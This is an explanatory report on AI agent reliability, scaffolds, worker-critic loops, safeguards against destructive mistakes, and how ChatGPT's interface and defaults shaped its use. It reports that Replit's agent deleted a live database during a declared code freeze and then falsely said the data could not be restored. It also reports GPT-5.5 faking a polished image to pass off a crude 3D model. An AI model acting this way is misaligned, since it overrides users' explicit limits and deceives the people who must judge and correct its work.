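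Other agents become less accurate during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting point that the evidence doesn't confirm. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict. Multiplying the success rates of the steps in a 20-step job can therefore give an estimate that is much too high or too low, so a user who wants to know how often an agent finishes the job has to test all of it.

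A run that has gone wrong may also be hard to recognise. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used AI judges to label each step of failed runs as correct or incorrect. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Someone who checked only that step would see nothing wrong, because the agent had made its mistake earlier and carried on from it.

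A system can also do the work correctly and then report it wrongly. On the 20-step chains that at least one model could solve, Wan and colleagues found that 77% of failed runs had made all the required changes correctly and gone wrong only in the final answer, for instance by omitting a field. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the benchmark's simulated systems, so the exact share is weak evidence about other work. A user who saw the wrong answer and started again might repeat a payment or an order that had already gone through.

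### Easy questions, asked many times

Evidence on newer models comes from much shorter tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. By the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The researchers estimated this measure from six attempts at each question.

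The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, their average score fell to 86%, with individual scores ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time, though about 4 points of that gap came from refusals to answer.

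If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because they tend to fail on the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like agent A. It solved 97.9% of questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is closer to agent B. It solved 85% at least once and 61% on all four.

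Even a consistent failure can be hard for the user to foresee, though. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four question variants, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who had watched a model correctly count the mugs in three pictures would reasonably trust it with the fourth. The type of task is the best available guide to where a model will fail. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, made up 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the consistent pass rate by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and by 3 on visual ones.

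These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. The volunteers who tried one question from each family, without calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores, and they weren't asked to answer all four variants four times.

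Consistency improved quickly between recent versions. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of the families by the strict measure and Fable 5.2 passed 74%, while the single-try score rose from 86% to 93%. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of families failed fell from 16.6% to 7.6%. This trend is more encouraging than the one Rabanser and colleagues found, although answering a short question is much simpler than handling an airline booking.

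### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Such gains lend some support to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. A model that is always right is necessarily consistent, and full confidence is justified in all its answers. Rabanser and colleagues reply in their appendix that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can still differ as agents A and B do. The researchers also expect agents to keep falling short of perfect accuracy, since new benchmarks get harder as models improve.

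The objection starts to apply to consistency well before agents succeed every time. An agent with an average success rate of *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring outcome consistency separately therefore adds little on tasks where models succeed 99% of the time. Measuring robustness and severity is still useful, because the same agent might fail much more often when users phrase their requests in an unfamiliar way, and the 1% of attempts that fail could leave files misplaced or deleted.

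In *New Paper*, an essay about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that users might tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors are completely unpredictable. But for high-stakes unattended work, they think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for this. How much accuracy a job needs depends on how much damage a mistake would do. In the expense-claim example, skipping a ten-minute check made sense above about 98% accuracy if an undetected error lost the user 600 minutes. By the same formula, the user would need 99.9% accuracy only if an error lost them around 10,000 minutes, or nearly 170 hours of work. A deleted database could do that much damage, but a wrong expense claim is unlikely to.

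Extending the past trend in a straight line would make agents fully reliable in about three years. In their essay, the researchers reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. Under strict scoring on Humanity's First Exam, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate of 7.6% is less than half its predecessor's, but getting below 1% would take about three more halvings, and getting below 0.1% would take more than three beyond that.

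Marc Brooker, who works on software at Amazon Web Services, predicts in *It's time to be right* (2026) that the rate of defects will limit the opportunity for AI agents more than their capabilities will. He classifies defects by how often they occur and how serious they are, and asks who could use an agent in each case.

| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | People who can accept rough work, such as a one-off script | Almost nobody |
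| **Rare** | Almost everybody | Experts who can review and repair the work |

The least obvious case is the bottom right, where rare but serious defects restrict an agent to experts, because finding and fixing one can require more understanding than building the software did. Brooker's own example is minor. An agent took five tries to draw a particular statistical curve, and after each wrong version it insisted that he had the shape wrong. He knew the curve and kept asking, but someone who didn't would probably have used the wrong picture.

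Brooker offers this as a hypothesis he hasn't measured. His defect rate also depends on capability, since it combines how good the agent is with how hard the problem is. The practical claim is that developers should work more on an agent's worst results and less on its best ones. That fits Epoch's chart-making task, where occasional failures mean people have to keep checking the output. It fits Epoch's other tasks less well, because more consistent results wouldn't be enough to meet the acceptance standard.

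## Tools, context and checking loops around the model

Brooker advises developers to improve an agent's worst results. They usually can't change its model, because only a few companies train leading models, but anyone who builds a product on one can change the scaffold around it. Some failures are also easier to fix in the scaffold. When Wan and colleagues' agents made every required change but left a field out of the final answer, a simple program that checked for missing fields could have caught the mistake.

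### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a booking website rejects 29 February, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The scaffold first assembles the *context*, all the text the model receives as input for its next output. It combines the owner's request with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The site's code is too long to include, so the model requests a search for the word "date". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then requests one of the files, finds the rule that validates dates and requests an edit.

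The scaffold makes the edit and runs the site's tests. One test fails because the new rule also accepts 29 February 2100, and 2100 won't be a leap year. The scaffold adds the error message to the context, the model requests a second edit, and the tests pass. The scaffold then saves the changed files and shows them to the owner with a summary.

A run can fail at any of these steps even when the model is able to write the fix. For example, the model may request a tool that doesn't exist. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 300 office and software tasks. They inspected 261 runs of the small model Qwen3.8-27B in a scaffold called Goose and found 69 requests for missing tools, nearly all for "read" or "read_file". Goose expects a model to read text files through the command line, which other models managed to do. The OpenCode scaffold has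 a "read" tool, and Qwen made no such mistakes there. Qwen averaged 65.1 points out of 100 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. The bad requests affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other runs, the agent kept reconsidering details and never wrote the plan it was supposed to carry out.

Information can also go missing from the context. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds shorten or remove older material during long runs. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a scaffold called Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool's result with a notice before the model had seen the result. Yao and colleagues found this in 38 of 237 runs. In one repair job, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its fix until its 46th request.

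A check finds only the kinds of mistake it is designed to find. In one task, an agent had to collect documents from several people, one of whom had supplied a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. The agent downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the files it had selected and found nothing wrong, because its records agreed with one another. To find the mistake, it would have had to compare its records with the original messages.

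Finally, an agent can do good work but fail to deliver a result that can be scored. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four scaffolds with four models and recorded whether each run ended normally with something a grader could score. On one benchmark of 30 tasks, only a little over a third of MiniMax M3's runs with OpenAI's scaffold Codex CLI ended that way. Those runs scored about 95 out of 100, but the model's overall score was 36. Some of the difference may be because it finished the easier tasks.

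### What each part added in 2024

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured several of these parts separately. They argued that models are a new kind of software user and need an interface designed for them, an *agent-computer interface*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, once with only the standard Linux command line and once with added commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The share of tasks it solved rose from 11% to 18%, while the average cost of a solved task rose only from $1.46 to $1.67. They then changed one part of the interface at a time.

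| Version of the scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Context keeps all earlier results, not just the last five | 15.0% |
| Edit command without a syntax check | 15.0% |
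| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Linux command line only | 11.0% |

Without the edit command, the agent did about as badly as with the plain command line, so the better search and viewing tools helped little on their own. The agent also did worse with a search tool that showed one match at a time than with no search tool. That tool resembled those in editors for human programmers, but the agent tended to go through every match and could use up its budget or context. Each percentage point is three tasks, so chance could explain the smallest differences in the table.

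The syntax check rejected edits that would introduce major errors and prompted the model to try again. This helped because mistakes tended to accumulate. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that drop is probably because the edits that failed were harder.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already estimated how much training such improvements could replace. They define the *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique as

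*C′*/*C*,

where *C* is the computation used to train a model and *C′* is the amount needed to train an equally good model without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as five times the training computation would. Using published results, they estimated that most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than 9 on many benchmarks, and one agent scaffold was worth more than 10 on a coding benchmark.

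The comparison with training can make these gains look broader than they are, because each estimate applies to particular benchmarks, while extra training tends to improve a model at many kinds of task. Several of the techniques also train the model a little further, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost, so they aren't purely changes to the scaffold. Others make the model more expensive to run instead. The coding agent needed about 80 times as much computation to run as a simple prompt with examples, and its user pays for that on every task.

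### How much the choice of scaffold matters now

By 2026, several teams had run many models through the same set of scaffolds. For nine of the ten models in Harness-Bench, the best scaffold scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher than the worst on the 274 general tasks, which exclude tasks with images and other media. The gap for the tenth model, Qwen, was 39.2 points. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, reports a median gap of 8.6 points across five scaffolds and a maximum of 15.4.

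Much of the gap in Harness-Bench comes from one weak scaffold, Nanobot. Without it, the gap for each of the three GPT-5.6 models shrinks to about 3 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot also cost about three times as much per task as the OpenClaw scaffold and completed fewer tasks in full.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gaps. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was about 16 points. The best scaffold also depends heavily on the task. The table shows average scores for two models on 45 bug-fixing tasks and on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with a long context.

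| Model and scaffold | Bug fixing | LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 in OpenCode | 62.8 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI | 30.6 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 in OpenCode | 48.9 | 27.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI | 10.6 | 54.0 |

For both models, Codex CLI was the worst of the four scaffolds at bug fixing and the best on LOCA-Bench. So a company that chose a scaffold from the bug-fixing scores alone would choose badly for long planning jobs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the ranking of models was similar across scaffolds on one benchmark and quite different across scaffolds on another, though with wide margins of error.

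The gap between the best and worst scaffold overstates what most users could gain by switching, because few start with the worst one and part of the gap is luck. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and Liu and Han found that rerunning a scaffold changed about as many outcomes as replacing it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in a test with only 15 tasks, run-to-run noise was about as large as the differences between scaffolds.

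A better estimate comes from choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and measuring the benefit on another. When Yao and colleagues did this, models fully completed about 2.6 percentage points more of the tasks than when they all used the same scaffold, but the average score barely changed. The benefit can be larger when the alternative is a generic scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

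Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the SWE-agent exercise in *Beyond the Model*, adding parts to a minimal scaffold to find out which ones produce the gains. They used 200 tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one.

| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
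| Helper agents for specific jobs | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the context | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts, including planning and saved procedures | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The successful helpers had narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. General-purpose helpers, such as one for software design, made the results worse. Shortening the context reduced the text the model had to process by 54% and 77%, which saved money but lowered quality. Saved procedures for recurring jobs had smaller effects here but can matter more elsewhere. In *Harness^2* (2026), an improved scaffold raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average on office and coding tasks from 72.4 to 80.8, and removing the scaffold's saved procedures lowered the average to 75.5.

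Individual runs suggest the full scaffold helped the agent decide how much to investigate. On one ProgramBench task, the minimal agent tried the original program 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it tried the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, the minimal agent tried the original only 3 times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. With the full scaffold, it tried the original 45 times first and passed 75%.

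### A second agent that inspects the work

SWE-agent checked syntax with an ordinary program, but no ordinary program can tell whether a client would accept a floor plan or an advertisement. Some scaffolds use a second AI agent to judge that. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such scaffold, a *worker-critic loop*. The organisation used it in 2026 to test agents on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects.

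The worker agent produces a deliverable, and the critic inspects it as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief. The worker revises until the critic accepts the work or the project reaches its budget, which was $50 for most models and $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. The critic is a separate agent because workers tend to overrate their own output.

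The organisation reports that the loop improved results, but it didn't publish a comparison with and without the loop. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, the strongest publicly available scaffold for its model, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The published scores therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the critic.

A critic's value depends heavily on how many bad deliverables it lets through. Suppose 30% of the worker's drafts are acceptable, the critic approves 90% of those, and each rejection leads to a new draft of the same average quality. If the critic also approves 20% of the unacceptable drafts, the share of acceptable work among everything it approves is

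(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2),

or 66%. If it approves 60% of the unacceptable drafts, the share is only 39%, not much better than with no critic. Real revisions may do better than this, because the worker knows what to fix, or worse, if fixing one fault introduces another.

AI critics seem prone to approving bad work. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators who score the projects. The judge, calibrated on older models, accepted 2.3 to 2.9 times as many deliverables from two newer models as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of it. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file, which requires software skills that current agents often lack.

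An engineer at Anthropic had a similar problem in early 2026 with a scaffold for building whole applications. The critic, which was also Claude, would find real faults, decide they didn't matter and approve the work. The engineer revised its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable, but still found it easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make the worker critical of its own output.

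The engineer gave this scaffold and a single agent the same request, to build a tool for making simple video games. The single agent's tool looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold, with its planner, worker and critic, produced a game that could be played, at more than 20 times the cost. This is only one example, and much of the improvement may have come from the planner, which turned a one-sentence request into a detailed specification.

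### Limiting what a mistake can destroy

A critic that inspects finished work is too late if the agent has already deleted something, as happened in the Replit incident mentioned earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr's account, the agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

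The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). If he had believed the agent, the loss could have been permanent.

The code freeze was an instruction that the software didn't enforce. Lemkin's app also used the same database for testing and live data, which he hadn't realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable" and should never have been possible. Within days, the company began introducing separate databases, initially as a test version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

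| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agent works on a test database, while the published app uses the live one | Faulty code can still reach customers when the user publishes it |
| Checkpoints | The user can return to an earlier version of the project | Someone has to notice the problem |
| Planning-only mode | The user can discuss changes before the agent makes any | It doesn't enforce a freeze when the agent is in its normal mode |
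| Access to Replit's documentation | The agent can look up how to recover data | The agent can still give a wrong answer |

The separate databases are the strongest of these safeguards because they don't depend on the agent's judgement. A model follows instructions most of the time, but it can't delete live records through a connection that reaches only the test database. In Replit's standard setup, according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app has its own.

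Undo is useful for mistakes that permissions don't prevent. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a checkpoint saves the code, files, conversation and connected databases together. Restoring only the code could leave it incompatible with the data. Undo can also do damage if used carelessly. Replit makes users type "restore" before restoring a backup of the live database, because getting the current data back afterwards requires help from its support staff.

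A reliable undo can also make unattended work worthwhile at a lower success rate, because errors discovered later take less time to fix. This assumes that somebody notices the error while a good backup still exists. A backup can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so an agent that can send emails or make payments may still need a person's approval before doing so.

### Which gains last

Newer models have made some parts of scaffolds unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company's engineers had the scaffold clear the context and start a new agent with notes on the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so the engineer who built the application scaffold left out the context resets.

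With Opus 4.6, the same engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages and had the critic inspect the app once at the end instead of after each stage. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the worker built apps with fewer features. The critic had become a waste of money on tasks the model could do reliably alone, but Anthropic found it was still useful on harder ones. When the agent built a music-production program, for example, the critic found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

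Broader comparisons also show that the choice of scaffold matters less with stronger models on familiar coding tasks. Hu and colleagues note that on SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over the minimal scaffold fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores differed by almost 16 points between two scaffolds with GPT-4o and by about 4 points among three scaffolds with Claude Opus, though the Opus figures mix two versions of the model.

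One reason may be that AI companies train models on this kind of work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that a good scaffold can generate examples for training the next model. If that model learns from the examples to search files and test its changes, it needs fewer instructions to do so, and the scaffold adds less to its performance.

The decline doesn't apply to all work. On ProgramBench and on a set of varied tasks built around existing software projects, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode consistently helped only the more capable models. Weaker ones apparently couldn't use its extra features. As models improve, a scaffold can therefore become more valuable for writing a whole program, even if it becomes less valuable for fixing a small bug. Even strong models can depend on the scaffold to finish a job. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in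 Harness-Bench, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% to 32% depending on the scaffold.

The parts of a scaffold most likely to disappear are those that make up for a particular weakness in the model, such as detailed instructions for a task the next model can do unaided. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* predicts that the need for parts that manage context or separate roles will depend less on the model's strength, since a job longer than the context window will always need some scaffold. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), a comparison of three scaffolds, found that the developers of DeepAgents were removing parts, while those of Pi were adding session records and ways to recover from interruptions.

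Permissions and backups are also likely to remain useful. A more capable model should delete the wrong data less often, but it will probably get access to more systems and work longer without supervision, so each mistake could do more damage.

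## Interfaces, defaults and use in teams

A better scaffold changes which jobs an AI system can finish. Other product work leaves the system's abilities roughly the same but changes who uses them, how often and for what. Offering a model through a chat window instead of a programming interface can do this, as can changing a default setting. A company can see the effect on usage within days, but it needs different evidence to show that users are better off.

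### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, was trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which made it awkward to use. Researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more requests for stories, presumably because writing prompts often come in lists. Users could get better results by putting worked examples before a request, but they had to know how to do this.

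Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow plain requests and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In the first of three steps, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors themselves, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives every answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer it is

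1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers either one is 50%. If one leads by two points, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. Ranking is an efficient way to collect the data, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

In the third step, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and further training shifted the model towards answers with high scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors, because too much training towards high scores can teach a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training so that the model would lose less of what it could already do.

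The contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of the training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen set of examples in front of each request. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best examples. A patient and skilled user could therefore already have had part of InstructGPT's advantage. The training gave everybody that part by default, along with a clear further advantage that an hour of prompt-writing didn't provide.

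InstructGPT falls between model work and product work. Its training changed the network itself, as model work does, but it took less than 2% of the computation needed to train GPT-3 and mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which is the aim of product work. People preferred InstructGPT's answers even though it did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Some of the improvement went beyond ease of use. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

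These comparisons measure preference, which is only part of usefulness, because the better of two answers can still be one that the customer couldn't use. The contractors judged answers to other people's requests and sometimes had to guess what those people wanted. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the result doesn't just reflect the tastes of the people who trained the model.

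### ChatGPT's launch

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model with a chat interface that it described as a sibling of InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same way as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished its initial training early that year.

Access changed much more than the model did between InstructGPT and ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered InstructGPT to customers of its programming interface. ChatGPT was free and open to the public, and its users could ask questions and follow-ups without writing code. It had more than a million users in less than a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022).

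The people who built ChatGPT didn't think a jump in ability explained this. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman of OpenAI says the models barely differed on standard benchmarks but ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models behind the programming interface were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in training.

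ChatGPT's launch is good evidence that a company can greatly increase the use of a capability without increasing the capability much. It's weaker evidence about the chat window in particular, because OpenAI also made ChatGPT free to use. Schulman's colleague Liam Fedus says the conversations added to its training data had a big positive effect too. Those conversations changed the model rather than the interface.

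Later growth is even harder to attribute. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. By 2026 it had roughly 900 million weekly users. OpenAI replaced the underlying model several times over those years, and better answers presumably attracted users too.

None of these figures measures how much the answers helped users. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and the user counts would have included people who believed them.

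### Letting the software choose the model

By 2025 ChatGPT users could choose from a menu of several models, such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Some were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They are slower and cost more to run, but generally do better on hard questions. Most people stayed with the default, GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a *router*, software that chooses a model for each request. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model that answers most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted figures on how many people used reasoning models on a given day. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reproduces these figures.

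| | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

Even among paying users, 93% used no reasoning model on a typical day before the change. The software developer Simon Willison took the figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the menu, which he called the "old model picker" (Willison, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, credited GPT-5 with solving two problems. People who hadn't known the menu existed would now get a reasoning model when their question needed one, and nobody had to make sense of a confusing list of models any more.

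The router probably caused much of the increase, but Altman's figures don't isolate its effect. GPT-5 was new, and people were trying it out. OpenAI was also raising the limits on reasoning use, and Altman had promised an interface change that would make reasoning easier to turn on manually. The figures count people who used reasoning at least once in a day, so they don't measure the share of questions answered with reasoning or whether those people got better answers.

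GPT-5's router also failed for part of the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber", as Altman admitted in a post that Willison quotes. Some users missed GPT-4o's manner, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI brought the model back after conceding that it had misjudged the demand. So changing the default to a more capable model can still take away something users valued.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on impatience, since people have learned to expect that faster software is better. The reversal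 could serve as a rough test of the router's effect. If free users' use of reasoning then fell back towards 1%, the router had probably caused most of the rise.

Impatience is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a reasoning model takes *w* minutes longer to answer and raises the chance of success by *g*, and the user would otherwise need *H* minutes to do the task by hand. The extra wait saves time only if

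*gH* > *w*.

If reasoning raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and adds a one-minute wait, it is worthwhile only for tasks that would take more than ten minutes, which excludes a fact the user could look up in two. But this calculation assumes that the user notices every wrong answer. Many people asking about a medicine or a contract wouldn't, and for them the wait could be well worth it even if the question is short. A single default can't suit both cases, so a router that works well would be useful. Mowshowitz thought the first router was okay but not great, and partly random.

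OpenAI has since improved the default model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, with answers that the company described as more accurate. Paying users could keep the previous version for three months, which may reflect what happened with GPT-4o. People who never choose a model benefit from this without knowing about it, but the gain comes from a better model rather than from product design.

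### Asking for advice and handing over work

Chatterji and colleagues used AI models to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to mid-2025, so that no researcher had to read them. They classified 49% as "asking", where the user wants information or advice, 40% as "doing", where the user wants the model to produce something, and 11% as "expressing", where the user wants neither. Only 4.2% of the messages concerned computer programming.

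At work, by contrast, about 56% of messages were requests to produce something, and nearly three-quarters of those were for writing. About two-thirds of all writing requests, whether for work or not, were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. That is a fairly safe way to use an unreliable system, because someone who wrote the original can usually tell whether the new version is wrong.

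Work also made up a shrinking share of ChatGPT messages. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. But the study covers only personal accounts, so it excludes use through an employer's plan.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents its findings as evidence of economic value, but it mainly counts messages. Its closest measure of benefit is satisfaction. Users rated answers to asking messages more highly than the results of doing messages, and an automatic classifier produced the same ranking. Chatterji and colleagues argue from this, and from who uses ChatGPT, that it helps people make better decisions, but they didn't check any decisions. They also cite experiments on what Americans would pay for generative AI, which put its value to them at $97 billion or more in 2024. These experiments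 are better evidence that people benefit from having generative AI, but they don't measure how much of the benefit comes from the interface.

In 2026, David Deming, a Harvard economist and one of the researchers on the ChatGPT study, reviewed the usage reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He concluded that people use the three companies' chatbots in almost the same way, and that the important difference is now between chatbots and agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 79% of coding interactions ran autonomously. The longest runs came from people who knew the subject of the work well, whether or not they were skilled programmers. That makes sense if an agent's user spends less time producing the work and more time specifying and judging it.

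The number of people using agents is growing quickly from a small base. Codex, an agent OpenAI built for programmers, grew from 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to about 8 million in mid-July, according to company figures in The Next Web (2026). That was still under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. More than a million people were using Codex for work other than software.

In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which offers an agent to people who don't program. Use of the company's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, the model that runs the new product. Altman had also repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage adoption. As with GPT-5 a year earlier, OpenAI changed the model, the product and the limits within a short period, so the increase doesn't show which change mattered most.

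Agents also account for most of the text that OpenAI's models generate for business customers, according to Deming's review. Their share of the text exaggerates their share of the useful work, because an agent can produce many pages of commands and intermediate results to reach one answer.

### An AI teammate on more than twenty teams

Chatbots and agents usually serve one person. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, describes an agent shared by a whole team. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used the agent over five months, exchanging over 41,000 messages with it.

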